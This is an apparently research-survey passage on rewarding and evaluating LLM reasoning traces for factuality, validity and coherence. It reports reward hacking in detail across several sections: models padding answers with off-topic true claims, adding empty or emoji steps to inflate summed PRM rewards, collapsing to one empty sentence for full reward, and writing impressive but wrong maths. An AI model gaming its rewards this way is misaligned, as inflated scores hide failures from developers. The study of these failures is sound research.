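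An early run showed how a factuality reward can go wrong. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

The reward they settled on has a term for each of three qualities:

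R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is nearly the precision. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each extra claim add less than the one before. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. λ is the weight on detail and μ is the weight on the judge's verdict. If the logarithm is natural, going from 25 supported claims to 50 adds 0.007 to the reward at λ = 0.01 and 0.07 at λ = 0.1. Winning the comparison adds 0.1 at μ = 0.1.

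Chen and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the trace format by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. To get the examples, they sampled ten responses to each of about 3,000 questions and kept the one with the highest precision. They then trained the model with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions. They also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses instead of scoring new ones as the model changes. VeriScore took about two minutes per response, too slow for reinforcement learning, so they ran its steps in parallel and got it below five seconds.

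The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
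| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by almost 25 points, but the judge preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term gave the highest precision in the table and a large increase in supported claims, but also the lowest win rate. Anyone who looked only at the two factuality columns would choose that model. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Such statements are easy to get right, which explains how precision and detail could rise together.

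Replacing the detail term with the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with the precision-only run and brought the win rate to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues chose this model, trained without a detail term, as their main one. With all three terms and a heavy weight on detail, the model produced 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but its win rate fell back to 45.7%. The relevance term evidently limits padding only when padding earns less reward than winning the comparison.

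The DPO model's precision is almost the same as the main model's (67.8% against 68.1%), but its win rate is nearly 17 points lower, so precision alone cannot distinguish between the two models.

All of these results depend on automatic evaluators, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked them, citing the $4 cost per response from the FActScore work. They also accept that training may have fitted the model to the quirks of VeriScore. To reduce that risk, they changed both the judge and the language models inside VeriScore between training and the final evaluation. This guards against the quirks of one language model, but both versions of VeriScore extract claims and search Google in the same basic way, so any weakness in that design would affect both.

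### Why the answers did not shrink

Chen and colleagues present their reward partly as a way to stop answers from becoming short and vague. But the number of supported claims rose above its starting level of 23.5 in every GRPO run in the table, including the one that rewarded precision alone. It fell only in the fine-tuned model, to 17.5. That model was trained on responses chosen only for precision, so the most likely explanation is that this selection favoured short answers. The two hand-written examples in the prompt that produced those responses may also have influenced their length.

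The "+1" in the denominator might explain the difference. Chen and colleagues include it only to avoid dividing by zero, but it also lowers the score for a single true claim from 1 to 1/2, while 45 true claims out of 50 still score 45/51, or 0.88. This removes the reward for the most extreme shortening. It does much less to discourage moderate shortening, since ten true claims out of ten score 10/11, or 0.91, which is still higher than the score for 45 out of 50. It also gives little reason to write more, since a model that is right 75% of the time scores 0.73 with 40 claims and 0.74 with 80.

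The "+1" is therefore at most part of the explanation. This is inferred from the formula, because Chen and colleagues did not report a run without the "+1". GRPO also started from the fine-tuned model, which had lost detail it could regain, and adding general true statements raises both the number of claims and the precision. However, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shortening as a common failure in its reinforcement learning experiments, where the model avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. One attempted remedy was a bonus for answers that an LLM judge found more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. The bonus barely increased the number of claims, possibly because the judge still preferred shorter, more accurate answers.

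### Rewarding particular facts

Counting supported claims measures how much supported information an answer contains, but not whether it includes the information needed to answer the question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, replace the count with a checklist for each question. They sample eight answers from the untrained model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and minor points, they use the supported claims as the checklist. The training reward combines the share of checklist items that a new answer covers correctly, its accuracy on the items it attempts, and a truthfulness score. A small trained model gives this score to every claim without any search.

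A checklist handles the Wildes answer better than a count of facts does, because facts about immigration law would match few items on a list about Leon Wildes, however many the answer included. Those facts could still raise the truthfulness score, so the checklist's protection against them depends on how much weight it gets.

In one experiment with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they rewarded truthfulness without the checklist, using a plain average with no "+1". On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724 and recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. This is the shortening that Chen and colleagues did not see in their GRPO runs. On two other sets, LongFact and Factory, recall changed little, so the effect depends on the questions as well as the formula. The reward also included a length penalty and a small bonus for general quality, so the experiment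 is an imperfect test of the "+1".

Training with half the weight on truthfulness and a quarter on each checklist part raised LongWiki precision to 0.552 and recall to 0.681. Training on only the checklist parts also raised recall slightly, to 0.678, but lowered precision to 0.424. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the same failure in rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of points an answer should cover. Because an answer can cover every point and still contain a lot of poor material, the paper adds a precision term and uses a weighted harmonic mean of that term and the rubric score as the reward.

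The checklist contains only facts that the untrained model could already produce, a limit that Li and colleagues acknowledge. If all eight sampled answers omit an important fact, the checklist omits it too. The checklist therefore encourages a model to state what it knows but gives no credit for anything new.

### What these rewards leave unscored

Neither the three-term reward nor the checklist scores the trace. Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore on the answer alone, and the trace affected the reward only through the required format and the answer that followed. Their results show that a model can learn to write traces that precede more accurate answers even when the traces aren't graded. They don't show whether the traces themselves are accurate, or how a factuality reward on the traces would change them. Li and colleagues list the lack of supervision over intermediate reasoning as a limitation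 of the checklist method.

The results still suggest some risks in scoring traces. Short, safe and off-topic text raises precision wherever it appears, and padding may be harder to notice in a trace because fewer people read it. The relevance term would also be hard to apply to traces. A judge can compare two answers to "Who is Leon Wildes?", but it is much less clear which of two traces is more relevant when one explores a possibility that the other never considers.

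A further problem appears in one of Chen and colleagues' sample outputs, a trace about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The trace contains the street address and a claim that the model has verified it before. The model had no search engine, so at most it was recalling the address a second time. A claim extractor would check the address and probably skip the remark about verification, since nobody can look that up. The factuality score would then be the same with or without the remark, although the remark might well make a reader trust the address more.

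Chen and colleagues tried scoring the traces after training, but not for use as a reward. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to rate from 0 to 10 how much each trace helped make the answer factual, detailed and relevant. The model gave the vast majority a 9 and the rest an 8. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be unable to judge this reliably, and they left the ratings out of their main results.

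## Scoring validity

Unlike scoring factuality, scoring validity requires no outside evidence. The evaluator needs only the earlier steps and the rules of arithmetic and logic. But people use "validity" for two different properties, and most available evaluators measure something slightly different from either.

### Entailment and absence of error

Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers studying factual and commonsense questions usually consider a step valid if the earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it. Researchers studying mathematics and logic usually consider a step valid if it contains no error, such as a miscalculation or a wrong conclusion from the premises.

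The two definitions often give the same result, but they can differ for steps that follow a mistake. This is why annotators may disagree about "20 − 14 = 6" when it follows "4 × 3 = 14". The step passes an entailment test, but £6 is the wrong change. The weaker test, which only requires that a step not contradict earlier ones, also accepts anything unrelated. For example, "Maya lives in Leeds" passes even though nothing in the trace supports it.

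Nwadike and colleagues combine the two ideas, calling a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its field and the steps are consistent with each other and with the conclusion. This definition is sensible for a finished argument but hard to apply to a trace in which the model revises earlier steps.

### Human labels

The best-known human labels for steps are in PRM800K, a dataset from OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people grade the steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for MATH, a set of competition math problems. PRM800K has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

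Each step received one of three labels. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. A positive label therefore reflects some utility as well as validity, and a correct step with a difficult calculation could count as negative. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels beyond mathematics, has a more explicit rule that a step is bad if checking it would take extensive effort.

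Labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept the cost down and made the comparison with labels based on final answers cleaner. After an early phase, they mostly saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, since these were the most likely to expose its mistakes. Even so, about 73% of the labelled steps were correct. An evaluator that approved every step would therefore agree with the labels about 73% of the time, so plain agreement is a poor way to judge an evaluator.

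Lightman and colleagues then trained a PRM on the labels and used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. These results are good evidence that human step labels help with selection, but they don't show what happens when a model is trained to raise the score, because the model that wrote the solutions never received the PRM's feedback.

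### Trained scorers and judges

Most PRMs learn from labels like these to estimate the probability that a step is correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the score of step t as r = σ(f(x, s₁…sₜ)), where x is the question, s₁…sₜ are the steps so far, f is the network and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. Training penalises the network for giving a low probability to a step labelled correct or a high one to a step labelled wrong. In the hybrids that write a critique first, the score is often the probability that the model's next word is "yes" rather than "no".

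Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for a system that searches documents while it reasons. Its research team labelled 50 traces by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps. A second audit compared the judge with a frontier model and measured agreement on each type of step using kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning, which made up just a tenth of the steps in the audit. Overall agreement can therefore be good even when agreement is near chance on the steps that a validity score is meant to grade. The low kappa doesn't show that judges are bad at spotting invalid steps, because the judge had to decide whether each reasoning step provided new and useful information, which is partly a question about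 utility.

### Mechanical checks and translation

A short program can find "4 × 3 = 14" in a trace, recompute it and mark the step wrong every time. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks like this wherever possible, including recomputing arithmetic, testing a puzzle's solution against its constraints, running a proof checker, and repeating a model's tool calls. They regard grading by rubric as weaker evidence. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly distinguishes a program, which checks a step, from a process reward model, which predicts whether the step is right and can therefore be gamed by the model it scores.

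However, a program checks only what it was written to check. A calculator accepts "Maya's change is 12 − 3 = 9" because the arithmetic is correct, even though the quantities are wrong. The checks in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* test whether each operation returns the type of result that it declares. They need no labels and catch every violation of that rule, but where an operation declares a number, they accept 14 as readily as 12.

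A program can check an inference only if the step is written in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) labels steps using Z3, which determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, and Isabelle, which checks proofs. For logic problems, the method turns each step into a separate inference and checks it with Z3. For school word problems, a language model with 7 billion parameters first writes the formal statements.

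That translation is the weak point, because the proof checker verifies only the formal statement, not the original sentence. If a trace says that four pens at £3 come to £14, a translating model might write 4 × 3 = 12 instead, and the checker would then approve a wrong step. A bad translation could also make a correct step fail.

Prose also leaves assumptions unstated. The answer of £8 assumes that Maya bought nothing else and had no discount. If the translator adds these assumptions, it supplies part of the reasoning being tested. If it leaves them out, a strict checker may reject a step that any reader would accept. Remarks such as "this looks too large" or "let me try a small case" have no obvious formal version. If the scoring system skips them, the model can write such remarks without any risk to its score.

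Formal labels remain attractive for training a PRM because the program makes no mistakes about the statements it receives. But a PRM trained on them is still a network that predicts validity from ordinary prose.

### From step scores to a trace score

Most uses need one number for the whole trace. The table shows four common ways to combine the step scores, with each correct step scored 1 and each wrong step scored 0.

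| Trace | Mean | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one of them wrong | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, plus sixteen trivially true steps | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Four steps, all correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One sentence that claims nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Padding inflates the mean, as in the earlier sentence-level example, but it inflates the sum much more. Under the sum, the padded wrong trace scores almost five times as high as the correct one. Padding doesn't raise the minimum or the product, but both give full marks to a trace containing only a sentence such as "Let us solve this step by step", because a trace with no claims has no errors.

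Real scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so the product and the minimum also differ from each other. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step was correct, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does the same. Multiplication penalizes long traces. Twenty-five steps at 0.98 each give 0.60, while five steps, four at 0.98 and one at a doubtful 0.7, give 0.65. The minimum would put the long trace far ahead, at 0.98 against 0.7. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests, where the product reached 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%, a gap of three problems in 500.

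The minimum has a different problem with length, because it depends only on the lowest score the evaluator gives any step. If an evaluator wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, a flawless trace of 34 steps has only an even chance of avoiding a rejection.

### Padding and repetition

Selection applies these rules to traces that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model can change how many steps it writes, and the standard method credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. This is the sum in the table, usually with later rewards discounted.

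In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus a score of up to 1 for each step from a process reward model (PRM). Six empty steps that score 0.9 each therefore earn 5.4, more than the reward for a correct answer.

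The model learned to raise its total reward by adding steps. One trace, for a question about the tenth term of a sequence, began with steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Solve" (0.93), none of which advanced the solution. Later steps consisted of one word or an emoji. The PRM gave these low scores, between 0.1 and 0.2, but even a low positive score added to the total, which reached 146.42. Gao and colleagues confirmed the weakness by showing that adding nonsense to a correct solution, or repeating a step in the middle, raised the total reward. A fixed penalty per step did not remove the incentive to add steps.

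| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Answers and PRM scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Answers and normalised PRM scores, after two passes | 29.66% |
| The same, after five passes | 12.36% |
| Answers and PRM scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Answers and PRM scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Answers and PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

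The model trained on both rewards ended up less accurate than before training, even though it was still rewarded for correct answers. Normalising the PRM scores only delayed the drop in accuracy, so a developer who checked after two passes would have seen little wrong.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step score and replaces any positive result with 0. A good step then adds nothing to the total and a bad step lowers it, so the model cannot gain reward by padding. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. If the scores are r₁, r₂ and r₃, followed by a final step that gets no process reward, the total is (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁. Adding more steps therefore cannot raise the total above the first score.

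Both remedies stopped the collapse, but the best combination beat the plain answer reward by less than one percentage point. The evidence that unbounded sums are harmful is therefore stronger than the evidence that bounded PRM scores add something useful. The PRM's labels also recorded whether continuations from a step reached the right answer, so the experiment is better evidence about adding up step rewards than about validity labels.

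*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained its PRM on PRM800K, so its results bear more directly on validity. With summed rewards, training collapsed almost immediately. The PRM gave high scores to opening steps that analysed the problem and negative scores to mistakes in the solution, so the model learned to write only the opening steps and never attempt a solution.

The method replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum. Suppose three steps score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8. With an undiscounted sum, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. The credits are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8, so even the wrong middle step gets positive credit. With the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get 0, so the credits are −0.5, −0.5 and 0. In both cases, the algorithm then subtracts a baseline. In practice, the method uses a smooth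 version of the minimum rule, which gives lower scores more weight.

With this change, training on PRM rewards alone matched training on answer correctness and took about 30% as many steps. The best model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer rewards added on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. This is the strongest result here in favour of training on a validity score, and it depended on the choice of aggregation rule.

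Even with the minimum, Cheng and colleagues saw models game the reward by cutting their output to one step or to none. They had to change how the algorithm computes its baseline to prevent the one-step outputs. Answer rewards are also vulnerable to repetition. Some long, highly repetitive traces ended in answers that the checker accepted, and rewarding these made training collapse within five updates.

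### What two scorers rewarded

Before the training runs that illustrated Goodhart's law earlier, Tiwari and colleagues tested their evaluators. They took traces from ProcessBench, had GPT-4o alter either the trace or the question in one of eight ways, and measured how each PRM's score changed. They used GPT-4o again to filter out alterations that had not worked as intended, and people reviewed the cases in which the score moved by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

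| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four alterations keep the mathematics the same, and neither PRM's scores changed much. The other four should lower the score sharply, but often didn't. Adding an assumption barely changed Skywork's scores, while under Qwen some traces lost nearly their whole score and others almost nothing, a split that the average doesn't show. The results for unrelated questions are unclear, because Tiwari and colleagues' description is hard to reconcile with the averages. They write that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with a typical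 drop of about 0.8, and that Qwen mostly fails to penalise it.

They conclude that these PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning, which goes somewhat beyond what they tested. Three of the four damaging alterations change or remove the question, so they mostly test whether a trace fits its question. The fourth adds an assumption. In the published example, it is that two numbers are greater than 20, which need not affect the calculation that follows. None of the eight alterations introduces a wrong sum or a faulty inference, which would have tested validity most directly.

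The training runs are more worrying. They used problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. In the run with Qwen's PRM, which looks for the first error, the model's output collapsed to one empty sentence within 100 updates, with a reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0%. Training had produced the case in the last row of the aggregation table.

The other run used a small Skywork PRM, which predicts success, so a bare promise to begin would not score well. The model instead wrote elaborate but incorrect mathematics, and its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy stayed at or below 3–4%. One scorer rewarded empty text and the other rewarded impressive text, so it might be harder to score well on an evaluator that combined them than on either alone.

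In the rephrasing experiment described earlier, new wording lowered this model's average score by 0.169, or 43% of what it had gained in training. In the table, rephrasing lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02, probably because the table used ordinary traces, whereas training had favored phrasing that this PRM scores highly. A test on ordinary text can therefore miss a PRM's sensitivity to style. The two results are not fully comparable, because the table describes the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Tiwari and colleagues also don't report scores for rephrased traces from the untrained model, so a small part of the 0.169 may be a drop that any rephrasing would cause.

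The evidence is also limited to one model with 1.5 billion parameters, two training runs and two families of PRM. Because that model solved almost none of the problems, gaming the score was nearly the only way to raise its reward. Cheng and colleagues also rewarded something close to the minimum, and their models did learn mathematics. One of those models also had 1.5 billion parameters, though it was specialised in mathematics, so size alone does not explain the difference. The difficulty of the problems, the PRM and the baseline may all have contributed. Taken together, the results suggest that a minimum score allows the collapse onto one empty sentence but does not make it inevitable, so developers have to guard against it.

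### Suppositions, guesses and corrections

Good reasoning often contains false statements. For example, this short proof shows that there is no largest whole number: "Suppose n is the largest whole number. Then n + 1 is a whole number, and it is larger than n. So there is no largest whole number." The first sentence supposes something false that nothing earlier entails. The last sentence contradicts the first, which is the point of the proof. Both sentences would fail a simple entailment test, so taking the minimum score across sentences would give this correct proof a 0.

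A proof checker handles assumptions easily because a formal proof records where each one begins and ends. An entailment classifier receives only a pair of texts, without that record. An LLM judge or a PRM can learn that "suppose" introduces an assumption, but it must also track which later steps depend on that assumption, possibly over many pages.

Guesses cause less trouble when they are worded as guesses. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, the model needed a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. It tried 3, noted that 9 does not work, then tried 5 and found that 25 does. The PRM accepted every step. Each sentence was true as written, because it said what would follow if the guess were right. If the model had written "The number is 3. No, that fails", the same search would have contained a false statement.

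Corrections are harder still to score, and the rules for labelling them conflict. Suppose a trace has three steps: "4 × 3 = 14", "No, 4 × 3 = 12", "20 − 12 = 8". In PRM800K, labelling would stop at the first step, so a PRM trained on that dataset gets no labelled corrections. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect, so the correction counts as a second mistake. In *VersaPRM*, a step that corrects an earlier one can count as good, and so can a step that leads in the wrong direction if it was logical to try. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, does not automatically mark later steps wrong because of an earlier error, but it counts the whole protocol as correct only if every step is.

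| Labelling rule | Step 1 | Correction | Step 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRM800K* | wrong | no label | no label | – | 0 |
| *AutoPRM* | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| *VersaPRM* | wrong | right | right | 0.67 | 0 |
| *BioPRM* | wrong | right | right | 0.67 | 0 |

The minimum is 0 in every row, the same as if the model had never corrected the mistake. Under the strict form of Cheng and colleagues' rule, the correction gets a credit of 0 because it comes after the worst step, while the steps that led to the mistake lose credit. The rule therefore penalizes making the mistake but does not reward correcting it, unless the reward also depends on the answer.

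This could make a model explore less. Suppose a cautious style solves 40% of problems, and 90% of its traces have no invalid steps. A more exploratory style solves 70%, but only 40% of its traces have no invalid steps, because the model tries routes and then retracts them. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus w times the minimum step score, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.9w for the cautious style and 0.7 + 0.4w for the exploratory one. The cautious style gets the higher reward once w exceeds 0.6, even though it solves far fewer problems. A model could also keep exploring but stop writing down its failed attempts, which would raise the score and make the trace less informative.

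A developer can reduce the penalty for self-correction by leaving retracted steps out of the score, or by asking the judge to grade only the steps that the final answer relies on. Either change creates a new loophole. The first lets a model write any number of invalid steps without lowering its score, as long as it retracts them. The second requires someone to decide which steps the answer relies on, and a trace written so that the answer appears to rely on very little will again be the easiest to defend.

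## Scoring coherence

A coherence score has to detect steps that rely on something the trace has not introduced, such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" when nothing before it explains the 42. Lee and Hockenmaier, who give this example, regard coherence as more subjective than factuality, validity and utility.

### Four kinds of coherence score

The most direct method is to list what each step uses and check that it appears earlier in the trace. A program can do this when the solution forms a graph of quantities. In the pens problem, 8 depends on 20 and 12, and 12 depends on 4 and 3, so a trace that subtracts 12 before computing it fails. Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that graphs will work for commonsense questions or for mathematics beyond arithmetic word problems. In those domains, an evaluator has to learn from labelled examples, such as the missing-premise errors in PRMBench.

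Shuffling the steps of a good trace is a simple way to make incoherent examples, because it can put steps before their premises. A coherence evaluator should score the shuffled copy lower than the original. But some shuffled copies are still coherent, so labelling them all incoherent introduces errors. For example, the trace "Maya pays with a £20 note. Four pens cost £12. Her change is 20 − 12 = 8." has five other possible orders, and one of them only swaps the first two sentences, which does no harm. The test is also fairly easy, since a scrambled order is more conspicuous than one skipped premise.

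Sentence-similarity and language-model scores need neither a graph nor labels. ROSCOE, a suite of metrics that Golovneva and colleagues released in 2022, used both kinds of score. It compared vectors of the steps to find repetition and irrelevant material, and it measured how well an older language model predicted the text. It also used an entailment classifier to look for contradictions between steps.

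Similarity and predictability measure how smoothly a text reads, which is only loosely related to whether it has stated the premises it needs. A similarity measure will give "Four pens cost £12" and "Four pens cost £14" almost the same score. Repetition can raise the score unless the metric penalises it. If the similarities between neighbouring sentences in a three-sentence trace are 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.55. Writing each sentence twice in a row adds three comparisons of 1 and raises the average to 0.82.

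The fourth method is to give an LLM judge a rubric. In the first version of their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier found at least three published works that used judges for coherence, but only one or two for each of the other evaluator types in use. A rubric can describe missing premises in ordinary language, but someone still has to decide which omissions count.

### Which steps a trace may leave out

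WorldTree, a collection of explanations for school science questions, includes the step "A part of something is present in that something". Lee and Hockenmaier point out that two later sets of annotations disagree about whether this step is necessary.

Both decisions are defensible. Consider the trace "Leaves contain chlorophyll. Leaves are part of a tree. So a tree contains chlorophyll." Most readers would accept it, but a strict one could object that the conclusion relies on the WorldTree sentence, which the trace never states. If that sentence were added, the reader could then ask for another premise saying that the general rule applies to leaves and trees, a regress Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Every written argument has to leave something unstated. An evaluator trained on the first set of annotations would penalise the short trace, while one trained on the second would accept it.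 More labels of either kind would not show which evaluator is right.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) faced the same decision when they wrote the judge prompt for *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*. In one of their sample problems, Alice pays $54,000 for 3,600 acorns. A response that gives this total and then the correct price of $15 per acorn counts as faulty because it omits the division. In another sample, a response assumes that a sofa has four legs, which counts as acceptable common knowledge. The judge is supposed to flag an omission only if the step is "truly necessary for correctness", yet the acorn response gave the correct price without the division.

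### Training on answers alone

The judge was part of an experiment on whether rewarding only final answers changes a model's traces. Samineni and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4o then translated the model's responses into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and tagged four types of error:

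- a false premise, such as treating a monthly salary as an annual one
- a false rule, which includes wrong operations, faulty inferences and missing necessary steps
- a calculator error, such as 5 × 6 = 10
- a format error, meaning a final answer without the required box

A response with no tags counted as coherent. By Lee and Hockenmaier's definitions, most of these errors concern factuality or validity, and only the missing step concerns coherence.

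On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its traces were coherent. The paper gives the untrained model 0% on these problems, but this follows from the method, which counts a trace as coherent only if its answer is correct. Problems that both models solved allow a fairer comparison. On those, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one, reaching up to 96%.

Results from several samples need careful interpretation, because a problem counts as coherent if at least one correct response is free of errors. A model with more correct responses to a problem therefore has more chances to meet this standard. If each correct response independently has a 70% chance of being error-free, a problem with one correct response has a 70% chance of counting as coherent, and a problem with four has a 99% chance. Results from a single sample avoid this problem.

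The judge is a larger concern because it agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set that contained 25 responses for each type of error and 100 with none. A judge that never flagged an error would be right about half the time. However, agreement required the judge to identify the right type of error, and the judge often missed format errors because the translation into logic removed them. It may be better at simply separating flawed responses from sound ones.

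Samineni and colleagues conclude that training on answers made the steps fit together better, but they warn that this does not show that the reasoning is valid, because they could not formally verify the traces. The warning is justified, and the evidence modestly supports the claimed improvement. The experiment cannot show their other claim, that coherence can improve without a correct solution, because a trace with a wrong answer could never count as coherent.

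### Reward models without the question

Coherence can also influence a score that is meant to measure something else. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models that predict whether a solution is correct. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, changed its numbers, or cut some or all of the steps, and measured how much the scores changed. In the published plots for a small Skywork PRM, removing the question had the least effect, while changing the numbers had a much larger one, especially on GSM8K.

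They also used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the solutions for the Skywork PRM, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated those for the two Llama evaluators. The Llama outcome model scores whole solutions.

| What the evaluator saw | Skywork PRM, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 | Llama PRM, best of 8 |
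|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full trace | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Full trace, no question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of trace | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of trace | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Full trace, question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is internally consistent, without understanding how it relates to the question. Some of the evidence is less damaging to reward models than this suggests. A mathematical solution usually repeats the numbers it uses, so an evaluator can often infer the question from the trace. A good evaluator should also change its score when the question changes, because the old solution no longer answers the question. When the question was replaced with one from another problem, every candidate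 was a bad match, so selection with the Llama evaluators unsurprisingly stopped helping.

Without the question, the three evaluators in the table still kept between 71% and 81% of the gain from selection. They could not have checked directly whether a trace had misread the problem, so most of their usefulness came from the trace itself. Relying on the trace is fairly safe in best-of-N selection, where the candidates are genuine attempts at the question, but a model trained on such a score might learn to solve an easier problem neatly instead. Xu and colleagues did not train a model, however, and the large effect of changed numbers suggests that an evaluator that sees the question would catch some of these substitutions.

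### What TRACE measures

The best evidence that the structure of a trace can track correctness comes from *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, ICML 2026). Its metric, also called TRACE, gives each sentence one or more of eight labels. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument: claim, data, warrant (the reasoning that connects data to a claim), backing (support for the warrant), qualifier (an expression of certainty or doubt) and rebuttal (an objection or alternative). The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking. A small classifier assigns the labels, with an average F1 of 0.67 against human annotations.

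The score is

TRACE = 0.7·V + 0.3·C, where C = ½((good − bad)/total + 1)

V is the average score of the individual sentences. A plain claim or a piece of data scores 1, a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5, and a sentence that only monitors progress or raises an objection scores 0. C depends on the transitions between neighbouring sentences. A move from warrant to claim is good, a move from monitoring to qualifier is bad, and many others are neutral.

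70% of the TRACE score depends on each sentence's type, and no part of it checks whether a premise is missing or false. "The answer is E" scores twice as much as "The answer is probably E". In one published example, a trace that correctly diagnoses a patient scores only 0.42. It rules out one illness because the patient had no acute stress and another because six weeks of symptoms is too short. Both sentences score 0, although excluding alternatives is an ordinary part of diagnosis. TRACE therefore measures something closer to assertive, orderly writing than to coherence in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense.

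### Why the correlations differ

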